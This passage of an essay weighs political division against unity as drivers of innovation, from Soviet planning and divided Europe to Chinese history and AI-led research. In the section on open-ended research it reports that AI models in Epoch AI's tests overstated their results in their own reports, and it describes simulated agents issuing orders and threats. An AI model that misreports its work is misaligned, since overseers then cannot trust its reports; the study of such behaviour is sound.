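In most of these cases, somebody could describe success before the work began. That makes planning much easier, because the planner can compare approaches and knows when to stop. It also makes these projects very different from open-ended innovation. NASA landed six crews on the Moon and then ended the landings in 1972. In 1945, nobody could have planned most of the products on Kornai's list, because nobody knew people would want them.

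Every case also involved some outside pressure, so none shows how a state would behave without it. The Soviet Moon programme had a clear goal, a powerful opponent and several independent teams but still failed, so these conditions do not guarantee success.

### Comparing the two systems

The Soviet Union differed from the United States in many ways besides planning. It was poorer to begin with, and the Second World War did it far more damage. It was also much more closed, though a planned economy could in principle let its scientists travel. According to Kaser's review of *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, Berliner concluded that restrictions on travel in and out of the country were "perhaps the major reason" it was absent from the front rank of high technology.

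Repression also did direct damage. In the late 1930s the authorities forced Korolev and Glushko to denounce each other on false charges of sabotage, and both spent years as prisoners. Military spending took a large share of the country's talent. By 1990, according to Siddiqi, 87% of the Soviet research budget went to the industrial ministries, mostly for military purposes.

Divided Germany makes a fairer comparison, because both halves started with the same language, schools and industrial traditions. East Germany introduced the Trabant 601, a small car with a two-stroke engine, in 1964 and was still making it in 1990, while West German carmakers replaced their models repeatedly. But East Germany paid heavy reparations to the Soviet Union and lost millions of people to the West, many of them young and skilled.

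A comparison within the Soviet Union avoids most of these problems. Aircraft designers and shoe factories had the same government, schools and closed borders, but Soviet fighters, unlike Soviet shoes, were often close to the best in the world. Rival design bureaus and a demanding customer probably account for part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much, because the weapons industry also had first claim on materials and skilled people. It seems that planning alone didn't prevent innovation, and that the Soviet government could organise rivalry when it badly wanted results, though it had much less reason to do so for shoes.

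## Does political division make societies more inventive?

The Soviet Union always had foreign rivals, and no single authority has ever ruled the whole world. The closest examples are large empires with no equal nearby. According to the historian Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome*, Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and no later European power ruled more than about 20%. China broke up several times but kept reuniting.

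Even these empires were not singletons. Rome had Persia on its border, Chinese emperors feared the horsemen of the steppe, and neither government could supervise its subjects as closely as a modern one can. Still, if innovation needs rival powers, Europe after Rome should have had an advantage over China. Scheidel thinks it did, and he calls the lasting absence of a European empire the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution.

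### The case for a divided Europe

The idea that political division makes societies more inventive is at least as old as Edward Gibbon, who wrote in 1789 that "the emulation of so many active rivals" speeds up knowledge and industry. The economic historian Eric Jones called this arrangement of rival states the "states system". Joel Mokyr, a 2025 Nobel laureate in economics, has worked out in detail how it might have encouraged new ideas.

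Rulers competed for talented people. In 1666 the kings of France and Poland both offered well-paid posts to Vincenzo Viviani, a Florentine mathematician who had studied under Galileo. The Grand Duke of Tuscany then made a counteroffer and appointed Viviani court mathematician, as Mokyr (2017) recounts in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*.

In a politically divided Europe, people whose beliefs were unwelcome in one state could move to another. Philipp Marbach, a Lutheran, taught theology at Heidelberg until the ruler died in 1583 and Lutheran theologians were no longer welcome. He took a post in Klagenfurt and later a chair at Strasbourg (Becker, de la Croix and colleagues, 2026, *Political Fragmentation, Forced Mobility, and Knowledge Accumulation in Europe before 1800*). Marbach's surviving books mostly attack other theologians, so his move did little for science, but more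 original thinkers could leave in the same way.

A book banned in one place could still be printed in another. The Church banned Galileo's *Dialogo*, which defended the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, but a printer in Protestant Strasbourg reissued it in 1635. Galileo's last great work, the *Discorsi*, came out in Leiden in 1638, as Mokyr notes in a column for VoxEU.

Suppose any one government has a 90% chance of banning a dangerous book. If ten governments decide independently, the chance that all of them ban it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and with twenty it is about 12%. Catholic rulers often followed the Church's lead, so their decisions weren't independent. But the Jesuits, who wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy, could not do so north of the Alps.

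The same reasoning applies to funding. Columbus found a royal sponsor on his fifth attempt, according to Jared Diamond (quoted in Cabello, 2026, *Divided into progress!*). Earlier in the fifteenth century, Ming China sent large fleets on long voyages, then stopped when opinion at court changed. Scheidel calls this "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making" (quoted in Koyama, 2021, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*).

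Europe's rulers worked like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which a project needs only one approval to go ahead, whether it is good or bad. The experts who rejected Columbus's plan were right that Asia was much further away than he thought, and his voyages led to conquests that devastated the peoples of the Americas. The Ming court had spent a great deal on its fleets for little material return.

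### One community of scholars

Political division could easily have discouraged inventors by leaving each with a small audience or market. A treatise on astronomy takes as long to write for a hundred readers as for ten thousand. Mokyr quotes the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that Watt's engine was not worth making for three counties but well worth making "for all the world".

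Mokyr therefore adds the condition that scholars must be able to share ideas across borders. European scholars wrote in Latin, exchanged letters and printed books, and thought of themselves as citizens of a "Republic of Letters" that crossed borders. They made their reputations by publishing, so they had little reason to keep discoveries secret. They also competed fiercely for credit, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Europe's borders divided the patrons and authorities who could fund or punish ideas much more than they divided the scholars.

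Research on universities supports this picture. In *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*, De la Croix, Docquier and colleagues studied thousands of scholars and found that they gathered in the best universities and that the better scholars moved furthest. In *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio*, De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello (2026) simulated ideas passing between scholars who belonged to the same institutions. The simulated patterns fitted the actual spread of botanic gardens, observatories and Protestantism.

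However, *Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital* (2026) finds that Europe's many borders also kept talented people from moving. The two results may be compatible, because borders make ordinary moves harder but are very useful to people who have to flee.

### Did moving help?

Becker and colleagues tried to measure how much scholars gained from moving. They collected data on nearly 70,000 professors who worked at European universities between 1000 and 1800, and scored each on an index of eleven indicators, such as the number of titles in library catalogues and the length of the person's Wikipedia page. About 7% changed institutions. Of those who moved, 63% scored above zero, compared with 25% of those who stayed.

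Good scholars may get more offers, so Becker and colleagues looked at unplanned moves caused by a battle or an outbreak of plague within 20 kilometres, or by the arrival of a new ruler. They estimate that scholars forced to move by these shocks became about 40% more productive.

The estimate depends on a very large gain for a small number of people. In the calculation for battles, one forced move adds about 6.4 points to a scholar's score. The average score is 1.3, and the highest, Martin Luther's, is 19.7. Some of the gain could reflect long lives, since a scholar who lives longer has more time to encounter a battle and to write books. Becker and colleagues partly address this by following scholars from decade to decade, and find that those who moved after their first shock published more in later decades than those who stayed.

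They also built a model of how moving affects later generations. A young scholar who visits $n$ universities learns from one teacher at each and keeps the best of what they taught. Knowledge then grows in each generation by a factor of

$$\varphi(n)=n^{1/\alpha}\,\ell(v),$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the share of a teacher's knowledge that a stay of length $v$ passes on, and $\alpha$ is lower when teachers differ more. If $\alpha=2$, having four teachers instead of one doubles the first term. If each shorter stay passes on two-thirds as much as one long stay would, the scholar still ends up knowing a third more.

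Scholars in the model move too little, because moving is unpleasant and they ignore the benefit to their future students. Wars and plagues push them closer to the best number of moves. Becker and colleagues conclude that without these shocks, European knowledge would have developed centuries later, though that figure comes from compounding the estimated gains over many generations.

The model also contains a benevolent planner, who would choose the right number of moves without war. Becker and colleagues say their mechanism is not simply competition. A world authority might get much the same benefit by paying scholars to change universities, but scholars who needed to escape the authority itself would have nowhere to go.

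Cabello studies cities from 1100 to 1900. He measures political division around each city as one minus the sum of the nearby states' squared shares, which gives 0 for a single state and 0.75 for four equal ones. He measures creativity by the number of notable intellectuals and artists per inhabitant, also accounting for their fame. Cities in more divided regions later had more universities and more religious diversity. Their creativity grew more in times of religious peace and fell less in times of conflict, when persecution was less effective there.

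Cabello also looks at the early sixteenth century, when Charles V unexpectedly inherited so many territories that a large part of Europe came under one ruler. Creativity then slowed down. But Luther began the Reformation at almost the same time, in 1517, and Cabello himself blames religious conflict for the slowdown. It is therefore hard to know how much of the slowdown would have happened if Charles had inherited less.

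### China's early lead

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why the scientific and industrial revolutions took place in Europe when China had been ahead for so long. Historians call this the *Needham question*.

China's lead was especially clear under the Song dynasty (960–1279). Song craftsmen printed with movable type, sailors steered by magnetic compass, and soldiers used gunpowder weapons. *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) estimates that income per person peaked around the year 1000 at $1,430 in 1990 prices and had fallen to about $550 by the early twentieth century. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that eleventh-century Britain had less than half the income of the region around Kaifeng, the Song capital.

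The Song ruled a large and fairly unified country but had dangerous neighbours. They paid the Liao empire in silver and silk to keep the peace, lost northern China to the Jin in 1127 and finally fell to the Mongols. People can therefore use the Song to argue for rivalry, because of these neighbours, or for coordination, because of the country's unity.

Broadberry and Zhai find that productivity grew under the Northern Song, before the loss of the north, and mostly fell under the later Ming and Qing dynasties. They define productivity as output that the amount of labour, land, capital and education doesn't explain. China's richest region fell behind north-western Europe from about 1700. Incomes fell partly because the population grew faster than the farmland, which needn't mean that people had become less inventive. But Qing governments persecuted writers in what historians call literary inquisitions,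 and Chinese authors had nowhere like Leiden where they could publish beyond their government's reach.

### Counting inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, thinks China's decline began much earlier than Needham believed. He describes his evidence in an interview, The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). His team digitised the inventions recorded by Needham and by Chinese historians of science, which produced a database of more than 10,000 entries from the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century. SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, an account of a lecture Huang gave at Stanford, lists three eras:

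| Era of inventiveness | Dates | Who ruled China |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4th century BCE to 6th century CE | Warring states, then the Qin and Han empires, then mostly rival kingdoms |
| First decline | 6th to 13th century | Sui, Tang and Song dynasties, with a short period of division |
| Second decline | 13th to 20th century | Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties |

Huang argues that China was most inventive when it had the most political and ideological competition, particularly in the Warring States period and between the Han and Sui dynasties, from 220 to 580. But Huang's eras are too broad to separate division from unity well. The peak of about a thousand years includes roughly 440 years of unified rule under the Qin and Han. The first decline includes the Song, when China was at its richest. A country can grow rich by using old inventions more widely while making fewer new ones, so Huang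 and the economic historians may both be right.

An item counts as an invention in the database because Needham or another historian recorded it, and Huang says he cannot second-guess Needham. Simple inventions may also have come early because they were easier to find, which would produce a decline in inventions even if politics had no effect.

In the interview, Kaiser Kuo objects that China's divided periods were also its most violent, so war might have caused the inventions. Huang replies that war creates a demand for weapons but not the ability to invent them, and he plans to count military and civilian inventions separately. He admits that inventiveness did not surge when China broke up again in the tenth century. He suggests that 53 years of division may have been too short, and that Chinese thought had already become more uniform.

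Huang attributes that uniformity to the civil service examination, which the Sui emperors established soon after reuniting China. It led generations of talented men to study the same curriculum for jobs with the same employer, the state. But the examinations and lasting unity began together, so it is hard to tell from the database which of them mattered. A substantial share of the inventors in the database worked for the government. Huang concludes that a country needs both "scale", such as state support, and "scope", meaning a variety of ideas and competitors.

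### Other divided places

In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) adds other groups of competing states that innovated quickly, including classical Greece and the cities of medieval northern Italy. He cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons rapidly when China was divided and hardly at all when it was united. Turchin thinks states mostly improved by imitating successful neighbours, although some that failed to adapt disappeared, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours divided up its territory in the eighteenth century.

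But India, the Middle East and Africa were divided for much of their history and did not industrialise first. Mokyr answers that they lacked Europe's single market for ideas. The medieval Islamic world is harder for him to explain. After the caliphs in Baghdad lost control of most of this territory, scholars such as Ibn Sina moved between rival courts and wrote in Arabic for readers from Spain to Central Asia. Science flourished for several centuries, but no industrial revolution followed.

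Division also brought war, which encourages weapons research but destroys knowledge. The Thirty Years' War devastated much of Germany between 1618 and 1648. In China, the Song official Su Song built an elaborate astronomical clock in Kaifeng around 1090. Jin soldiers captured the city in 1127 and carried the clock off, and the Song could not build another. But unity was not always safer. Koyama cites research he did with two colleagues showing that wars were more frequent in Europe, but the most destructive wars before modern times were in China.

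### Coal, wages and geography

Europe was politically divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, which began in a single kingdom, Britain. Broadberry and Zhai find no lasting growth in income per person in Italy or Spain between 1300 and 1800, even though Italy itself consisted of many states. Division might still have helped by giving Britain access to ideas from across the continent, but something else must explain why Britain used them first.

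Historians have proposed many explanations. Some point to Britain's abundant coal and unusually skilled craftsmen. The Black Death killed about half of Britain's people and made labour expensive, which encouraged cloth makers to use water-powered machinery. Others emphasise representative government, or the land and raw materials that Europeans took from their colonies.

Scheidel replies that the rival explanations depend on division. Europe acquired colonies, for instance, because competing rulers paid for voyages. His argument is reasonable for colonies and perhaps for parliaments, since weak kings had to bargain with their subjects. It doesn't apply to coal, because Europe would have had the same deposits under any government.

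Geography complicates the comparison further, because whatever kept Europe divided may also have affected its economy directly. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) simulated small states fighting and merging across a map of Eurasia. In the simulation, either the mountains and coastlines or the fertile plain of northern China was enough by itself to unite China and keep Europe divided. Turchin is unconvinced, because only 1 of the 49 places from which the model unified China was near Xi'an, where unification most often began historically. He thinks attacks from the steppe pushed the Chinese into one large state, while western Europe was too far from the steppe to need one. A region that avoids such attacks might do better economically whether or not it is divided.

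### One industrial revolution

Becker and colleagues study tens of thousands of scholars, and Cabello studies cities over hundreds of years, but all of their data come from Europe. Both studies are good evidence about whether people within Europe benefited from moving or from having a border nearby. They are much weaker evidence about whether a divided continent will be more inventive than a united one, because Europe is only a single case for that question.

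Other regions cannot provide independent tests after 1800 either, because once Britain had industrialised, everyone else could copy its machines, and European armies controlled much of the world. India, for example, never had the chance to industrialise first, at its own pace.

Suppose we compare Europe, China, India, the Middle East and South-East Asia, and count all except China as divided. If division had no effect and each region was equally likely to industrialise first, the chance that a divided region would do so is four in five. If the condition is division combined with a shared scholarly community, only Europe meets it, and the chance falls to one in five. Europe's success is then stronger evidence for the thesis, but Mokyr chose this condition knowing which region had succeeded. Koyama, who is sympathetic to the thesis, says that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered".

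The individual cases are more convincing than the comparison of continents, because we can follow what happened. Galileo's book reached a printer whom his opponents couldn't control, and the Ming court ended voyages that no other Chinese government could resume. A single authority can stop a line of inquiry more completely than several can. These cases don't show how often it would want to, and the Song, at least, were willing to support a great deal of invention.

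The effects of division may also outlast it. Cabello finds that cities in formerly divided regions stayed more creative after unification, and he suggests this was because their universities and religious minorities survived. If he is right, a newly united world might keep innovating for generations with institutions inherited from formerly rival states.

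## Can one AI system search as widely as many different minds?

A newly united world might leave much of its research to AI. If it used a single system, it could run a million copies and give each a different problem. But all the copies would have been trained on the same data in the same way, so they might all miss the same ideas.

Running more copies of an AI system helps find unlikely ideas. Suppose that each time the system attempts a problem, it has a 1% chance of considering a certain approach. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance that it considers the approach at least once is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. But if its training has left it with no chance of considering the approach, a billion attempts won't help. Many different minds would have an advantage if some of them could think of approaches that the system can't.

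### Similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They chose 100 real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They then used a program to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

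When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity score above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Models from two competing companies, DeepSeek and OpenAI, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Competition between developers does not seem to have made their models very different.

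Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a style, which raises their score even when their ideas differ. When one answer compared time to a river and another to a thief, the typical score was still about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

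Nobody knows whether people would do better, because neither team has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Real human answers might also be alike, because people have been comparing time to a river since ancient Greece.

In a new test with 15 models, rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, though pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers also appeared. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35% across 12 topics, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. A better request can evidently make a model use its less common ideas more often, but it is less clear that it gives the model new ones.

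### The range of science

Scientists' use of AI provides evidence on a much larger scale. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a 2026 article in Nature, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They placed each paper on a map of topics with 768 dimensions, and measured how much ground a batch of papers covered by the distance from its centre $c$ to the furthest paper $p_i$:

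$$\text{knowledge extent}=\max_i \lVert p_i-c\rVert.$$

Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that didn't. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good reason to keep using it. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and they worry that science will neglect questions without much data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds that AI-based papers concentrate on fewer topics. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI.

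But only 0.75% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study used AI, and most of those used older methods, such as programs that classify images. Those programs did not choose the research questions. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who already worked on popular, data-rich topics may have found AI more useful.

Science as a whole does not seem to have narrowed much since language models became popular. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics stayed about as varied as before. Computer science had been narrowing since 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Biomedical papers appeared to become more alike after 2022, largely because more of them contained standard statements about licences and authors'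 roles.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that individual scientists have worked across a wider range of fields since language models spread. Science as a whole could still have narrowed. If a thousand physicists all took up the same problem in biology, each would have broadened their work, but together they would cover fewer topics.

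AI can also draw researchers to neglected subjects. In July 2021, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, because AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none. A central authority could do this deliberately by paying for data in neglected fields.

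### Hundreds of mathematics problems

The best evidence that one system can search widely comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

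The model's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. A system that could only rearrange familiar methods would be unlikely to produce such a proof.

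Many human minds can share a blind spot too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how an AI system found a mathematical object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. The article suggests that this paper was one reason mathematicians had struggled to find the object. Thousands of them could have looked for it independently, but many trusted the same paper.

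However, generations of mathematicians had already posed all these problems, and choosing a good problem is a large part of research. In August 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

Mathematics also has unusually good tests. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, says that finding solutions to its ten problems would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. The model then wrote each argument in a form that a computer could check. When attempts are this cheap and a computer can check the results, a system can try strange approaches thousands of times and keep whatever works. In biology, testing a strange idea usually requires a laboratory and several months.

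OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its models had learned from the work of many independent mathematicians. If there were only one AI system, it could still learn from that work, but its developers might have less reason to keep improving it.

### Open-ended research

Models do less well when they must come up with ideas that a computer can't check. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five ways of organising the models' work to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. Each attempt started from five papers and a request for something new.

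AI ideas in the same area were more alike than human papers, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Combining models helped only a little, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

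The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because human authors bring years of different experience to the same five papers. Four of the five models were also fairly small. But the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so more capable models may not produce more varied ones.

The research group Epoch AI ran more demanding tests, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' reports overstated these results.

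In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The tests are weak evidence about what AI will do in a century, because they cover only a few tasks and models are improving quickly.

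### A world populated by one model

In *TerraLingua*, researchers filled a small simulated world with copies of a single language model. *TerraLingua* starts each run with 20 agents on a grid. They look for food, send messages and have offspring with slightly different personalities, and none lives longer than 100 time steps. They can also write notes that outlast them, which later agents can read, change or destroy. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. Six of the eight versions turned out as follows:

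| Version | Average duration, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.84 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents unable to read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents with instructions to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. Being able to read earlier notes seems to have encouraged writing, since agents in the standard version wrote about 60% more than those who couldn't read them. Plentiful food did not prevent populations from dying out, though the longer memory may have been partly responsible for their decline.

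The table counts notes, which may not be new ideas. To measure novelty, the researchers had another language model score each note from 0 to 5 against all the earlier ones, so a first noticeboard would score higher than a tenth. That model was probably trained on much of the same text as the agents, and might miss the same things.

Copies of one model can still disagree. In one run, agents wrote some notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub" and others calling for freedom from orders. Later, an agent threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The agents' different personalities and histories were enough to divide them, although both sides used arguments that are very familiar from human politics.

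In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents separate memories and access to the real internet. Over about twelve weeks, the agents developed distinct identities and began to act more spontaneously. The project was a proof of concept, and people repaired failures and changed the software during the run, so it is hard to say what made the agents different.

### Can a finite system keep finding new things?

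There may also be a mathematical limit on what any closed system can produce. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that a system with fixed rules and a fixed starting point cannot generate an unlimited supply of information that was not already there in some form. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

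Standard reasoning about Kolmogorov complexity shows why a closed system has a limit. Suppose a program $L$ bits long runs without any input or randomness, and has produced the text $x_t$ by step $t$. Anyone can reproduce $x_t$ by running the program and stopping at step $t$, so its complexity is at most

$$K(x_t)\le L+\log_2 t+\text{a small correction}.$$

After $2^{100}$ steps, the text could contain only a little over 100 bits more information than the original program.

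New information has to come from outside an AI system, but a world authority's AI could get it without a rival. It could use telescopes, laboratories and people's reactions to new products. Even a Geiger counter would give it an endless supply of unpredictable numbers.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of innovation, because it is highest for pure noise, like the television static that Hughes and colleagues excluded from open-endedness. A short program could list every proof that follows from a set of axioms, so by this measure a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would add almost nothing to the axioms, even though mathematicians have spent years looking for one. A closed system could therefore keep making useful discoveries long after it had almost stopped producing new information in this sense.

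A closed, deterministic system with a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself, but this could take an extremely long time. A memory of 300 bits has $2^{300}$ possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real AI system would have far more memory, so the universe might become uninhabitable long before the system had to repeat itself.

The limit applies to competitive worlds too. Hegelich and colleagues say that connecting a finite number of finite agents does not remove it, and a dozen rival powers are still a finite system. They think a group needs a lasting external memory, and members similar enough to share ideas but different enough to generate them. But a shared archive would not remove the limit by itself, because if the agents wrote everything in it, they and the archive would form one closed system.

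### Creating variety on purpose

A coordinator with one AI system could give its copies different data, memories and instructions. It could also keep groups of copies apart for a while and then let them share their results, as Derex and Boyd did with their students. These methods should make rare ideas more common, and TerraLingua suggests that they can produce real disagreements. No one has yet shown that they can remove a blind spot that came from the system's training.

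The coordinator could also train several different systems. In the Core War experiment, four different models produced a wider range of programs than four copies of one, and a single research team ran them all. A unified world therefore doesn't have to depend on one model, but it would have to make sure its models really differed, which rival companies have not reliably done.

It may be harder to get varied judgements from one AI system than varied ideas. If a million copies of a model each propose an experiment, something has to choose which experiments to run. If a single model chooses, it might reject the unusual proposals that the copies were set up to produce, and asking a hundred copies of that model would be little better than asking one. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and found that models' ratings matched the average human rating less well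 for answers that people disagreed about. A system trained to predict what people generally like may be a poor judge of an idea that only a few would support.

In mathematics, a proof checker can accept a strange argument that every human and AI judge would have dismissed, but it doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving. As of December 2026, nobody has shown that a single AI system can keep choosing worthwhile questions for itself over many years. Human scientists have done so for centuries, helped by their disagreements about which questions matter.

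## Could a competitive world stop innovating?

Scientists can keep disagreeing only while someone funds more than one side of the argument. Many independent powers, each with its own budget, could provide that funding, but competition can reduce the variety of what they fund. Some powers lose and disappear, and the survivors may crowd into the same projects or become more alike, as the Core War champions did.

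Farming feeds more people from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this history to illustrate an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

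Assadi thinks any of three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban a practice that nobody wants but that gives its users an advantage. Independent powers could agree among themselves not to adopt it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a power could safely ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers' ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

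$$P(\text{no world government})\times P(\text{no strong agreement})\times P(\text{no strong defence}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers.

Innovation can continue in a future that nobody chose, as it did when farming led to cities and writing. But if competition alone determines what survives, a power can't go on funding research that doesn't help it keep up with its rivals.

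### Winners that shut out the rest

Competition can end because somebody wins. According to Assadi, the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems a little high, since a country that started at 15% and outgrew everyone else by the same factor as Britain would end up with about 76%. But this might still be enough to conquer the rest of the world, especially if the country could block nuclear missiles. Slow growth could have the same effect if the other powers stagnated, since an economy growing at 3% a year becomes ten times as large in 78 years.

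Goldstein and Salib reply that early leads in a market may not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives other people a reason to invent a substitute. If new entrants aren't enough, a democratic government can break up the company, as the American government did with Standard Oil.

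This reply is much stronger for firms than for states. Nobody can break up a power that already controls the world, and such a power could forbid the substitute. Weaker states may have to rely on defence. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that its nuclear weapons and artillery near Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would.

New entrants can also struggle in ordinary markets. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes work by the economists Akcigit and Ates, who attribute almost all of the decline in American business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. It is unclear why those firms fail to catch up, and the government had the power to break up companies throughout the decline.

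### Nothing to spare

Exploration needs spare resources because most attempts fail. Suppose a power has an income of 100 a year and is considering a project that costs 10 and has a 10% chance of bringing in 300. The project returns 30 on average, three times its cost. If the power needs 70 a year to feed and defend itself, it can try such projects every year until one works, but if it needs 95, it can't afford even the first attempt.

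In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains how competition could leave everyone that poor. People today are rich by historical standards because the economy has long grown faster than the population. But Bostrom imagines *uploads*, human minds running on computers, which could copy themselves almost instantly. If nobody limited their numbers, they would multiply until the average income was too low to pay for frequent copying.

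Room to expand would postpone this, but not for long. The territory of a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light grows with the cube of time. Between years 100 and 200, that territory grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold.

A better reply is that research can help a power compete. A power that cuts research to save money may soon face rivals with better machines, so competition could protect research budgets as well as shrink them. Goldstein and Salib add that a larger population makes each discovery cheaper per person, because everyone can use it. A $1 trillion discovery costs $100 per person in a population of ten billion, but only $1 per person in a population of a trillion. Agents who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a selfish reason to pay for slow research.

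Tight competition therefore seems unlikely to end all research. It is more likely to end research whose benefits come too late or help rivals as much as the power funding it. Basic science often has both disadvantages.

### Copying and expanding

Selection favours whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what invents most. Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, uploaded minds save effort by handing tasks to specialised programs, initially arithmetic and later language and even decisions about their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads that insist on doing these things themselves. Competition also favours standardisation, because programs that follow a common standard can work with more partners. Eventually the economy may consist of programs working for one another, none of them conscious.

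In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have no leisure or play. Humour, art and friendship once helped people survive and reproduce, but in the scenario nonstop repetitive work helps more.

Novelty continues in both scenarios. Bostrom sets aside futures in which complexity declines, and the society of outsourcers contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything today. He objects that it would be "an uninhabited society", with nobody there to benefit. His worry bears on innovation in one respect, because he includes scientific discovery among the activities that people enjoy for their own sake and that might disappear. Beings without curiosity might keep improving their machines without ever asking a question that had no obvious use.

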